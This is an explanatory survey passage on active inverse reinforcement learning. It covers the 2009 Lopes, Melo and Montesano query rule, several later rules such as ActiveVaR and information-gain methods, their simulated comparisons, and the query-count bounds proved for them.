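# Active inverse reinforcement learning: choosing which demonstrations to ask for

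## The 2009 algorithm and the ideas it rests on

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A learner, usually a computer program, observes a demonstrator (a person or another program) acting in various situations and infers a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how good it is for the demonstrator. The learner can then use that function to plan its own behaviour, including in situations where it never saw the demonstrator act. Most of these methods use whatever demonstrations they are given. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2009), by Lopes, Melo and Montesano, presented the first method in which the learner chooses the situations where it requests a demonstration. Choosing is useful because demonstrations take up somebody's time, and many only show what the learner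 could already have predicted.

### States, rewards and policies

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. For example, suppose a robot moves on a grid of six cells, two rows of three, with a charger in the top right corner. The cells are the states. In each one the robot has four actions (north, south, east and west), and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The dynamics are the rules for how actions change the state. Here each move has only one possible result, but in general an action can lead to several states with different probabilities. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

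Suppose the reward function gives 1 for each step the robot spends on the charger and 0 for each step elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts nine-tenths as much if it comes one step later. A robot that stays on the charger then collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. From the cell just west of the charger, the best move is east, which earns 0 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in discounted future reward.

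That 9 is a Q-value, the expected discounted reward from taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. In the same cell, north has a Q-value of 8.1 because the robot bumps into the wall and wastes a step. South and west have Q-values of 7.29 each. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

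Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy from a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed actions. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described a problem they called degeneracy, in which many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Suppose the robot always heads for the charger. A reward of 1 at the charger explains this, but so does a reward of 2, or a penalty of 1 on every other cell. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, but it is uninformative because it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

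### Keeping many rewards in play

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed that the learner hold a probability distribution over reward functions and update it as demonstrations come in, instead of looking for a single reward function, because several can explain the same behaviour. In their four-state example, an action taken in one state returns there with probability 0.4 and leads to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward on any of those three states explains the demonstrator's behaviour reasonably well.

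For this it needs a likelihood, meaning the probability of an observed action if a given reward function were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir use an exponential formula, which Lopes and colleagues take over. If Q(x, a; r) is the optimal Q-value of action a in state x under reward function r, then

P(a | x, r) = exp(η Q(x, a; r)) / Σ exp(η Q(x, b; r)), with the sum running over all actions b.

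A demonstrator who behaves like this is called Boltzmann-rational. The nonnegative constant η represents the learner's confidence in the demonstrator. At η = 0, all four actions in the cell beside the charger have probability 0.25. The demonstrator goes east with probability 0.57 at η = 1 and 0.99 at η = 5. As η grows without limit, the demonstrator becomes optimal.

Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, which has the same effect as doubling the constant η, so a demonstrator who cares twice as much is indistinguishable from one who is twice as careful. Someone therefore has to fix η beforehand. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still assume that the learner knows it, and they describe this as usual in the field. A fallible demonstrator can, however, be more informative than a perfect one because,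 as Lopes and colleagues remark, choices that include some inferior actions reveal a ranking, while flawless choices reveal only which actions are best.

Bayes' rule does the rest. The posterior, the distribution after seeing a set of demonstrations D, is proportional to the prior probability of each reward function times the likelihood of every observed state-action pair:

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) × P(a₁ | x₁, r) × P(a₂ | x₂, r) × …

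Suppose the learner thinks the charger is equally likely to be in the top left or the top right corner, and sees the demonstrator move east from the cell between them. With η = 1, that move has probability 0.57 if the charger is on the right and 0.10 if it is on the left, so the learner's probability that the charger is on the right rises from 0.5 to 0.85. A second move east from the same cell raises it to 0.97. Multiplying the likelihoods like this requires the demonstrator's policy to stay fixed over time. Ramachandran and Amir make this assumption explicitly, which rules out a demonstrator who is still exploring or learning.

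Lopes and colleagues also assume that the learner knows all the transition probabilities and lacks only the reward. The learner needs these probabilities because, to get the likelihood of even one move, it must find the Q-values by solving the whole decision problem under the candidate reward. This assumption is harmless on a six-cell grid but much less so for a robot in a kitchen.

### The query rule

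A learner with a posterior can use it to estimate which further demonstration would help most. In the 2009 method, the learner makes state queries, naming one state at a time for the demonstrator to supply the action. Lopes and colleagues based their way of choosing the state on active learning, where a program selects its own training examples. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes uncertainty sampling as the simplest strategy in that field. It picks the example whose label the model predicts with the least certainty. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible labels, which is zero when one label has probability 1 and largest when all labels are equally likely.

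This does not carry over directly, because the posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions and has no separate value for each state. Lopes and colleagues get around the difficulty by translating rewards into policies, which do differ from state to state:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Solve the decision problem for each one. This gives N policies, each with a probability for every action in every state.
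3. For one state and one action, collect the N probabilities. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and write down the fraction μ(k) of the samples that falls in each bin k.
4. Compute the entropy of those fractions, −Σ μ(k) log μ(k).
5. Repeat for the other actions in that state and average. The average is the state's score.
6. Query the state with the highest score, add the answer to the demonstrations, and start again from step 1.

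Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) point out in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm lacks a meaningful stopping condition, so in practice it runs until it has used up its query budget.

An example small enough to work by hand has three states, two actions in each (left and right), and ten sampled policies. In every state, each policy gives one action a probability near 1, so its probabilities all fall in either the lowest bin or the highest.

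| State | Policies choosing left / right | Entropy for left | Entropy for right | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 / 1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| C | 5 / 5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For state B, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). For C, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The learner therefore queries C, where either answer will be evidence against half of the samples. At A, the demonstrator would almost certainly choose the action that all ten policies already predict.

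Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, later described the method as query by committee. Each sampled reward is treated as a different expert, and the learner asks about the state where the experts disagree most. The score therefore ignores randomness that the policies agree on. If all ten policies agreed that left and right were equally good in some state, each would give left a probability of 0.5, all ten values would share a bin, and the score would be zero. The demonstrator's next action there would be unpredictable, but the learner would gain nothing from observing it.

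The rule uses bins because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and entropy is awkward to use with continuous quantities. Lopes and colleagues give no value for K, and the choice can change the query. Suppose the ten policies had put the probability of left at 0.905, 0.915 and so on up to 0.995. With K = 10, these all fall in the top bin and the score is zero. With K = 100, each has its own bin and the score is ln 10, about 2.30. That is far above the score of state C, even though all ten policies agree on what to do. Bajgar and colleagues similarly object that the learner may already know the best action in a state while the exact action probabilities remain very uncertain, and that the rule does not account for whether more precision would improve the learned policy.

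### Why the rule looks at policies

The score in the 2009 paper measures uncertainty about the policy, not the reward, even though the paper's title refers to "reward estimation". In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) describe their earlier method as querying the states where the learner is most uncertain about the correct behaviour. Brown and colleagues likewise group it with methods that reduce uncertainty over policies, and contrast it with later ones that reduce uncertainty over rewards.

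Lopes and colleagues chose this rule because different reward functions can lead to the same action. In the extreme case, a state offers only one action, so asking about it would teach the learner nothing, however widely the reward functions in the posterior vary. They distinguish the ambiguity that remains even when the policy is completely known from the ambiguity that exists because the demonstrations so far give too little information about certain states. The rule targets the second kind, the only one that queries can reduce.

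The argument seems right, but the approach has a drawback. Learning a reward function is appealing partly because it transfers. As Ramachandran and Amir observe, a learner that knows the reward can compute a new policy when the environment changes. Two reward functions may recommend the same actions under the current dynamics but different ones if the dynamics change, and a rule that scores disagreement about current actions does not distinguish between them.

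### Two ways to get the samples

Everything above depends on drawing reward functions from the posterior, which takes most of the computing time. The full version of the algorithm draws them with PolicyWalk, a sampler from Ramachandran and Amir's paper. PolicyWalk treats reward functions as points on a regular lattice with one dimension per reward parameter. At each step it picks a random neighbour of the current point and moves there if the neighbour has a higher posterior probability. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current point's. Over a long walk, the time spent at each point becomes proportional to its posterior probability. Because the sampler uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, it never has to compute the constant that makes them sum to one.

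PolicyWalk gets its name from carrying the current optimal policy along as it moves through reward space. A small step often leaves that policy optimal, which takes little computation to check. When it does not, the new optimal policy is usually close to the old one and can be found in a few steps. The method can still require a lot of computation. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of reward parameters if the rewards are scaled down far enough, but the bound becomes exponential if they are not. Lopes and colleagues report that a problem with 100 states took around 12,000 samples, each of which required solving a decision problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler that scales better than PolicyWalk.

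The faster version first searches for the single reward function that best fits the demonstrations. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the reward in the direction that most increases the likelihood. It then samples reward functions only near the result and scores the states as before. On a similar 100-state problem, this took about 50 adjustment steps and 20 samples, which meant solving about 70 decision problems instead of 12,000.

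Local sampling does not explore the rest of the posterior. Lopes and colleagues warn that it may misrepresent a posterior with several peaks, which Ramachandran and Amir describe as typical of inverse reinforcement learning. This would affect the queries as well as the estimate. Suppose the posterior has two peaks, one for a charger in the top left corner and one for a charger in the top right, and both fit the demonstrations about equally well. The search climbs one peak, so all the samples agree on which way to go from the cell in between. That cell then scores zero, although a query there would show which corner has the charger.

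### A search along a line

The first test in the 2009 paper is small enough to follow query by query. The states are 21 points from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the two actions move one point left or right. The learner knows that the reward has the form θ₁(x − θ₂)² and has to find the two parameters. The true reward is −(x − 0.15)², a hill with its top at 0.15. The initial demonstrations come from the ends of the line, going right at −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8 and left at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. They show that the curve is a hill, not a valley, with its top between −0.8 and 0.8. Lopes and colleagues set η to 500, which makes the simulated demonstrator close to infallible, and drew 400 samples per round with the full version of the algorithm.

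In the paper's example run, the learner queried 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order. The correct action is always to go towards the top of the hill, so the learner could infer from each answer which side the top was on. The answer at 0 was to go right, which left the stretch from 0 to 0.8. At 0.3 it was to go left, which left 0 to 0.3. The answers at 0.1 and 0.2 were to go right and left respectively, so the top had to be between those two points. By the fifth round, the sampled policies agreed everywhere.

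This is nearly bisection, which finds a point on a line by repeatedly halving the interval, as Lopes and colleagues note. The hand-worked table shows why. If the sampled hilltops are spread evenly over an interval, the middle state splits the policies 5–5 and gets the highest score. The top could initially be in any of 16 gaps between neighbouring states, and the four answers cut these to 8, 3, 2 and 1. Exact halving would also take four questions. The only visible departure from bisection is the query at 0.3 instead of the midpoint, 0.4. With evenly spread samples, those two states would score 0.66 and 0.69, close enough for sampling noise to reverse the order.

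Settles uses the same kind of problem to show active learning at its best. Locating a threshold on a line with error ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. He adds that this is a one-dimensional toy problem without noise. Here, a learner that asked about the 15 undecided states in random order would need between ten and eleven questions on average to cover both 0.1 and 0.2. Choosing the questions reduces that number because the two-parameter formula lets an answer at one state settle the action at many others. On a grid where every state's reward could vary independently, Lopes and colleagues saw no apparent advantage over random queries.

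## Simulated comparisons of query rules

After the search along a line, Lopes and colleagues tested their rule on grids, where its success depended on how much structure the reward had. In a 15 × 15 grid, the learner knew that a single cell held the reward and had to find out which one, asking about ten states per round. Over 50 trials, it matched the error of a learner that asked at random while using about a third as many demonstrations. In a 10 × 10 grid, every cell had its own reward between 0 and 1, unrelated to the others, and the learner asked about two states per round. Here 50 trials showed no apparent advantage, and Lopes and colleagues judged that the extra computation outweighed any small benefit. (The caption of their results figure labels the two grids the opposite way round from the text, but the text is explicit about which one showed the gain.)

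Both tests used the faster version of the algorithm, which samples reward functions only around one good fit. This shortcut may have contributed to the poor result on the 10 × 10 grid, because 40 samples around one point poorly represent a posterior over 100 unknown rewards. Lopes and colleagues instead attribute the result to the reward's lack of structure, which makes an answer in one state uninformative about the others.

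They also tried puddle world, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal while avoiding a penalty region, the puddle. The learner had to infer where the goal and the puddle were and how much each was worth. In the one run the paper shows, the learner's queries gathered around the goal and the puddle, as they should, but the paper doesn't show a learner that queries at random for comparison.

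### What the later rules score

The 2009 rule treats all disagreement alike, whether a wrong action would reduce value a lot or hardly at all. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) proposed scoring a query by how much value the answer should add. In the same year, Judah and colleagues adapted query by committee, a general active-learning method, to learning from demonstrations. Later rules include generalized binary search (Melo and Lopes), ActiveVaR (Brown and colleagues), action entropy (Kweon, Hwang and Park, 2023), and two based on expected information gain, or EIG (Bajgar and colleagues).

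| Rule | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Expected myopic gain | How much the answer should raise the value of the learner's policy |
| Query by committee | How evenly the candidate rewards divide over which action is best |
| Generalized binary search | How little support the leading action has |
| ActiveVaR | The regret of the learner's policy from that state in a near-worst case |
| Action entropy | How unpredictable the demonstrator's action is |
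| Reward-EIG | How much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward |
| PAC-EIG | How much the answer should reduce uncertainty about whether the learner's actions are good enough |

To compute expected myopic gain, the learner updates the posterior for each answer the demonstrator might give and plans again. The gain is the value of the new policy minus the value of the old one, both measured from the learner's current state under the updated posterior. The score is the average gain over the possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It is "myopic" because it ignores later queries. Suppose the sampled policies split evenly between left and right in two states, and a wrong turn reduces total reward by 1 in the first and 100 in the second. The 2009 rule gives both states the same score, while expected myopic gain is 0.5 for the first and 50 for the second, assuming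 reliable answers, no discounting, and a learner that is sure to reach both states.

Query by committee and generalized binary search are closer to the 2009 rule, but they count votes instead of sorting probabilities into bins. Each candidate reward function counts as a vote for the action that it makes optimal. Query by committee picks the state where the vote shares have the highest entropy, while generalized binary search picks the state where the leading action has the smallest share. The rules agree when there are two actions but can differ when there are more. Suppose there are six actions, and the leading action has half the votes in each of two states. In the first state, one other action has the remaining votes, and in the second, they are split evenly among the other five. The entropies are 0.69 and 1.50 nats, so query by committee picks the second state, while generalized binary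 search scores the two states equally.

ActiveVaR is named after value at risk, a measure used in finance. The learner starts with the best policy for the most probable reward function. For each state, it computes how much value that policy would lose from there under every sampled reward, then takes the 95th percentile of those losses. It queries the state where this loss is highest. Unlike the 2009 rule, which has no stopping condition, ActiveVaR stops querying once this loss is below a chosen threshold in every state.

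Action entropy is the entropy of the learner's overall prediction of what the demonstrator will do, summed along the expected path if the query is for a trajectory. It can be high even when the learner knows the reward, because several actions may be equally good. Reward-EIG removes this part of the entropy. For a state query, it equals the entropy of the overall prediction minus the average entropy under each sampled reward. If five actions are equally good under every sampled reward, both terms are ln 5, about 1.61, and reward-EIG is zero.

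The PAC in PAC-EIG stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard that a policy meets if its regret is very likely to be below a chosen limit. In each state, the learner compares its current action with every alternative and labels the current action correct, approximately correct or not correct, depending on how much value the alternative would add. PAC-EIG scores a query by how much information it is expected to give about these labels. Bajgar and colleagues do not score information about regret because the learner can be certain of its regret without knowing which action is best. Suppose one action returns 0 and two others return 50 and −100, but the learner does not know which of the two returns 50. If it takes the safe 0, its regret is certain to be 50, so there is no uncertainty about regret to reduce, even though the learner could do better if it knew which action returned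 50.

### When the choice of rule matters

Rules that count the cost of mistakes should do best where some states matter far more than others, and the experiments mostly bear this out. Cohn and colleagues compared expected myopic gain, the 2009 rule and random queries in a 21 × 21 version of puddle world with 2,500 possible reward functions. The agent always started from the same state, and they measured regret from there after each of five queries, at four discount factors:

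- **0.2:** A reward three steps away counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one, so only the states near the start matter. Expected myopic gain was well ahead throughout, and the 2009 rule did about as well as random queries.
- **0.9:** This matches the setting of the 2009 test. Expected myopic gain was ahead of the 2009 rule on queries two to four.
- **0.99:** The gap shrank, and the 2009 rule was ahead on queries four and five.
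- **0.999:** Expected myopic gain led again. A few steps through the puddle now cost little compared with a long stay at the goal, so it concentrated on mapping the goal region, while the 2009 rule had no such bias.

Expected myopic gain also had the best first query at all four settings. This is guaranteed on average because the rule maximizes the expected value of a single answer. Its loss at 0.99 shows that choosing the best query at each step does not always produce the best series of queries.

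Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the starting states. They ran 16 random grids per setting, with an independent reward in every state. In 10 × 10 grids where the agent could start in only two cells, they tested a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the learner's policy would visit it, and it reached zero regret by the fiftieth state query. ActiveVaR, Reward-EIG and the unweighted PAC-EIG all did worse, by about the same amount, so the weighting seems to account for the gain. In 8 × 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere and the demonstrator made more mistakes, the information-gain rules had lower regret than the 2009 rule and action entropy, but ActiveVaR roughly matched them.

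These results are somewhat at odds with the failure of active querying on the 2009 grid, since the rewards had no more structure than they did in that experiment. Different performance measures may partly explain this. Lopes and colleagues measured how far the learned policy was from the correct one, while Bajgar and colleagues measured regret from the starting states. A learner that always starts in one of two cells can know little about much of the grid without incurring any regret.

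Brown and colleagues compared ActiveVaR with the 2009 rule and random state queries in 8 × 8 grids where the reward depended on 48 random features. ActiveVaR reduced regret fastest. A smaller example in their paper suggests why. The 2009 rule made its second query beside a blue cell, in a part of the grid where the agent could not avoid blue, while ActiveVaR chose a state beside a yellow cell.

ActiveVaR's advantage over random choice was smaller when the learner showed the demonstrator eight-step trajectories to criticize instead of asking for actions. Brown and colleagues suspected that the rewards were so dense that almost any query was informative, so they built grids with sparse rewards and few informative starting states, where ActiveVaR's lead was much larger. In a related grid with a barrier, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case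 regret below 0.01. Because they designed these grids to bring out the difference, that figure is better read as a possible saving than a typical one.

On problems without such contrasts, the choice of rule may hardly matter. Melo and Lopes compared generalized binary search, query by committee and expected myopic gain on random decision problems with 10 states, running 200 trials on each problem. The three performed similarly at first. Generalized binary search ended slightly ahead in accuracy, but this made little difference to how well the learner performed the task. With 50 or 100 states, raising the number of actions from 5 to 10 hurt the performance of query by committee more than that of generalized binary search. Melo and Lopes link this to query by committee's entropy score, which counts disagreement over all the actions. They compared the rules only with one another, so these tests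 do not show how much any of them improves on random queries.

Generalized binary search and query by committee again performed very similarly on larger problems with more structure. Generalized binary search needed about ten queries on a driving problem with 16,875 states and about twenty on a 900-cell grid with trap rooms. These small numbers are less surprising given that the learner was choosing from 500 candidate rewards that always included the right one. Nine perfect halvings would be enough to cut 500 candidates to one, however many states there are.

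### How rules go wrong

Most of the early rules ask for one action at a time. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies queries for whole trajectories, which can suit tasks such as driving better than queries about isolated actions. Action entropy, the only earlier rule designed for such queries, failed completely in a test grid that had a goal worth 100, three types of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail" cell that the agent could never leave. In jail, all five actions are equally good, so the demonstrator picks among them at random and action entropy takes its highest possible value. The learner therefore asked for a demonstration from jail every time and learned nothing useful. With either information-gain rule, it found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs. Action entropy also stalled in the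 8 × 8 grids after about 50 queries, because it kept returning to states where several actions were similarly good.

ActiveVaR has a subtler weakness, which the same paper illustrates with two consecutive choices. In the first, one action is worth 2 and the other −2. In the second, the values are 10 and −10. The learner does not know which action is which in either choice. Regret measured from the first state includes a possible mistake in the second, so ActiveVaR selects the first state for the query when the discount factor is above 0.8. With a discount factor near 1, that leaves an expected regret of close to 10, whereas querying the second state would leave 1. Bajgar and colleagues still consider ActiveVaR a strong option, and their results support this view.

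Bajgar and colleagues' counterexample to the 2009 rule is less convincing. In one state, the better action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the best action is already clear. The only uncertainty is whether the demonstrator would choose it with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994. Bajgar and colleagues count these as two different values, which gives this state a score of 1 bit, against 0.86 for a state where the best action is in doubt. But with ten bins, as in their own experiments, both values fall into the top bin, the score drops to zero and the learner correctly asks about the other state. The objection still holds, but the example needs probabilities on either side of a bin boundary, such as 0.88 and 0.92.

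### What a better query costs

To use expected myopic gain, the learner must plan again for every possible answer to each query it considers. Cohn and colleagues compared it with the 2009 rule in a driving simulator, where the learner had to find which of 1,000 reward functions matched the demonstrator's attitude to collisions, tailgating and trailing other cars. The simulator had infinitely many states, so each rule scored a random set of candidate queries. The 2009 rule took about 1/200 as long as expected myopic gain to score each candidate. It chose better queries when the learner had less than three seconds to choose a single query. With more time, expected myopic gain chose better ones, because the 2009 rule did not benefit from the extra time.

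A hybrid of the two rules did best when computing time was short. It used the 2009 rule to rank 16 random candidates, then computed expected myopic gain for them in that order until time ran out. For a single query, the hybrid matched or beat both rules at every time limit. It also beat both over a sequence of queries when each rule had about two seconds per query. Expected myopic gain beat the hybrid when given twice as much time, but only from the third query on.

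Information gain can also be slow to compute. Cui and Niekum earlier proposed choosing trajectories for criticism by how much they were expected to reveal about the reward. In Brown and colleagues' tests on 8 × 8 grids, this method learned more from each query than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds per query, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

In the 2025 experiments, most of the computing time went to drawing samples from the posterior, which took between five seconds and five minutes per query. Scoring the states took negligible time for every rule. Bajgar and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, but they did not test expected myopic gain, the rule that aims most directly at a better policy. They considered a very similar rule that minimizes expected regret directly, but rejected it because it needed too much computation. Cohn and colleagues could use expected myopic gain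 because they had a finite list of rewards and could work out the value functions in advance.

### Lunar Lander and simulated demonstrators

Sampling also kept most of these experiments small. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids it with variational inference, which fits a distribution of a convenient shape to the posterior. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values, because computing rewards from Q-values takes only one step, while computing Q-values from rewards means solving a whole decision problem. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For the robot moving east onto its charger, that is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

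In random grids, Reward-EIG chose up to 30 starting points for five-step trajectories. The new method nearly matched a sampler that draws from the true posterior, while an older variational method stopped improving after ten queries. The next test used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose state consists of eight numbers, such as its position, speed and angle. The learner began with one demonstration, chose each further starting state from 100 candidates taken from the demonstrator's own flights, and received ten steps of behaviour per query. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random queries, the only baseline in this test. In the paper's tests on Pong and Space Invaders, two Atari games played from raw pixels, the method learned from a fixed set of 20 demonstrations per game and chose none of them.

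Programs supplied the answers in all of these comparisons, and the answers usually fitted the learner's assumptions closely. Melo and Lopes told the learner exactly how often the demonstrator would err. The demonstrator in Lunar Lander was a trained program that chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula, and the learner had the correct value of the constant η. Brown and colleagues used a real robot to set a table, but it only carried out what the learner had inferred, and the answers to the learner's queries were synthetic demonstrations across 100 trials. In their driving simulator, they gave the initial demonstrations themselves by keyboard and showed which states ActiveVaR would ask about, but they did not measure whether the answers helped.

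Simulations like these can show which rule learns the most from an ideal demonstrator, but not whether people would answer the chosen queries well. A Boltzmann-rational program's errors depend only on the gaps between Q-values, so it does no worse in a situation just because that situation is strange or confusing, whereas a person might. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) did test one mild departure from the ideal by giving the learner the wrong η. In grids with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability was safer than overestimating it. However, the demonstrator still followed the Boltzmann formula, and the test did not involve active querying.

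## What has been proved about choosing queries

The 2009 rule gave no improvement on the 10 × 10 grid with 100 unrelated rewards, and Melo and Lopes later gave a reason to expect little from any other rule there. A problem with |X| states and |A| actions has |A|^|X| policies that pick one action per state, and each is optimal under some nontrivial reward function. If the learner rules out none of these policies beforehand, it has to ask about every state, because an answer in one state doesn't reveal the right action in another.

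Structure in the problem can greatly reduce the number of answers a learner needs. With four possible actions in each of 100 cells, there are 4^100 policies. A query can at best split the candidates into four equal groups, so narrowing them down to one takes about 100 answers. In the 15 × 15 grid, where the learner knew that a single cell held the reward, there were only 225 candidates, so by the same reasoning the minimum was four answers.

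The argument does not fit the 10 × 10 grid exactly, because its rewards belonged to cells and cells share neighbours. For example, a policy that circles clockwise around a block of four cells prefers the top right cell to the bottom left one when it is at the top left, but prefers the bottom left cell to the top right one when it is at the bottom right. If moves always succeed, no rewards on the cells can make both choices strictly better. An answer at one corner therefore gives a little information about the opposite corner. This may help explain why Bajgar and colleagues did find gains on grids whose rewards were just as unrelated.

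### Which policy the 2009 rule examines

Whether the 2009 rule wastes queries on states where the best action is already clear depends on how one reads the rule. In Bajgar and colleagues' counterexample, where η is 2, a state with a clear best action (worth 5 or 7, against 1 for the alternative) scores higher than a doubtful one. In the doubtful state, each of two actions is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The actions are equally good 82% of the time, and each is better 9% of the time. The demonstrator's probability of choosing the first action is therefore 0.5, 0.88 or 0.12, and the entropy over these three values is 0.86 bits.

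Sorting the probabilities into ten bins removes the problem, but changing the rewards brings it back. If the better action is worth 1.2 or 2.5 instead of 5 or 7, the demonstrator chooses it with probability 0.60 or 0.95. These values fall into different bins, although the best action is as clear as before.

| State | Score with exact probabilities | Score with ten bins | Score with optimal policies |
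|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: 5 or 7 against 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear: 1.2 or 2.5 against 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The last column follows Cohn and colleagues, who use the optimal policy for each sampled reward and break ties evenly. An optimal policy always takes the better action, whether it is worth 1.2 or 2.5, so the clear state scores zero and even the repaired counterexample fails. Lopes and colleagues write only of the policy "associated with" a sampled reward, which could mean either the optimal policy or the Boltzmann policy. The objection holds if they meant the Boltzmann policy.

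### A bound for generalized binary search

None of this tells a learner how many queries it will need. For generalized binary search, which asks where the leading action has the least support, Melo and Lopes proved a bound. The learner starts with a list H of candidate reward functions, and the chance that its favourite is wrong after t queries is at most |H|(1 − λ)^t. To bring that chance down to δ, it is enough to ask

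t ≥ (1/λ) log(|H|/δ)

queries. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so doubling the list adds a fixed number of queries. The rate λ is a factor ε, which depends on the demonstrator's errors, multiplied by 1/4 or (1 − c\*)/2, whichever is smaller. The number c\* describes how well queries can divide the candidates, with lower values being better. With two actions, a true error rate e and an assumed error rate ê,

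ε = (1 − 2ê) × [(1 − e)/(1 − ê) − e/ê].

Suppose the demonstrator errs 10% of the time, the learner assumes an error rate of 20%, there are 500 candidates, and c\* is at most 0.5. Then ε = 0.6 × (1.125 − 0.5) = 0.375 and λ = 0.094. For a 5% chance of failure, the bound is ln(10,000)/0.094, or about 99 queries.

The theorem requires that the list contain the true reward, that each candidate have exactly one best action in every state, and that any two states be linked by a chain of states in which only one candidate's best action changes at each step. The search along a line meets this last condition, because moving one point to the right changes the best action only for the hill whose top lies in between. The set of all policies does not meet it. With three states and two actions, for example, moving between any two states changes the action recommended by four of the eight policies.

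The bound also requires the learner to overestimate the demonstrator's error rate. In the example above, assuming 15% instead of 20% raises the bound from 99 queries to 135, and assuming 11% raises it to 463. If the learner assumes the correct rate, 10%, λ is zero and there is no bound, although the algorithm can still learn. Melo and Lopes gave the learner the exact error rate in their experiments, and the test problems had states with several best actions, so the theorem does not explain why their learner needed only ten or twenty queries.

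The bound can also be loose where it applies. For a line with 16 possible hilltops and a demonstrator that never errs, it gives about 24 queries at a 5% chance of failure, but the learner in the 2009 example needed four.

### A bound for PAC-EIG

Bajgar and colleagues dropped the finite list of candidates. Their theorem concerns PAC-EIG, which seeks information about whether the learner's actions are good enough. It bounds the expected number of queries before the learner has a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, as judged by its own posterior. (This ε is a limit on regret and has nothing to do with the factor in the previous bound.) The proof has three steps:

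1. Suppose no policy meets the standard yet. A regret of ε spread over a discounted future requires at least one action that loses (1 − γ)ε or more, where γ is the discount factor. Since there are |S| states, in at least one of them the learner's action must be that bad with probability δ/|S| or more.
2. The learner always picks the action most likely to be best, so its action in that state is also the best one with probability at least 1/|A|. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would answer differently in the two cases. Observing the answer therefore yields at least a certain minimum of information.
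3. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite. Dividing it by the minimum gain per query gives the largest expected number of queries.

The result is

4 h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / [δ (1 − e^(−η(1 − γ)ε))²],

where h, the initial uncertainty, is at most log(3) |S| |A| (|A| − 1).

For an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, η = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the initial uncertainty is at most 844 nats. The guaranteed gain per query is only 0.00000003 nats, so the bound allows about 28 billion queries. With two actions, it still allows 44 million. In the paper's 10 × 10 grids, the weighted version of PAC-EIG met a stricter standard, with ε and δ both at 0.1, within 50 queries. The theorem proves that the method eventually succeeds, but the bound is too loose to predict how many queries it needs. It is loose because it assumes the worst at every step: that the probability of a bad action is spread evenly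 over all the states, that the alternatives are equally likely to be best, and that every query yields only the minimum gain.

Melo and Lopes describe generalized binary search as the first active method with a proven bound on the number of queries. Bajgar and colleagues claim the first guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes and write that all earlier theory assumes perfect rationality. But the 2013 theorem, which they do not cite, already allows for errors. Their theorem is new in other ways. It covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise, whereas the 2013 model treats all wrong actions in a state alike. It also allows a separate unknown reward for every state and action, and it guarantees low regret rather than recovery of the correct reward function. But it requires the learner to know η exactly.

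Both theorems assume that the learner knows the dynamics. Bajgar and colleagues cite *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli and colleagues, 2021) as a theoretical treatment in which the learner must estimate the dynamics, though with a demonstrator who never errs. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) presents a method that explores an unknown environment while learning how the demonstrator behaves there. The method uses its earlier observations to work out how much uncertainty remains.

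### What state queries cannot reveal

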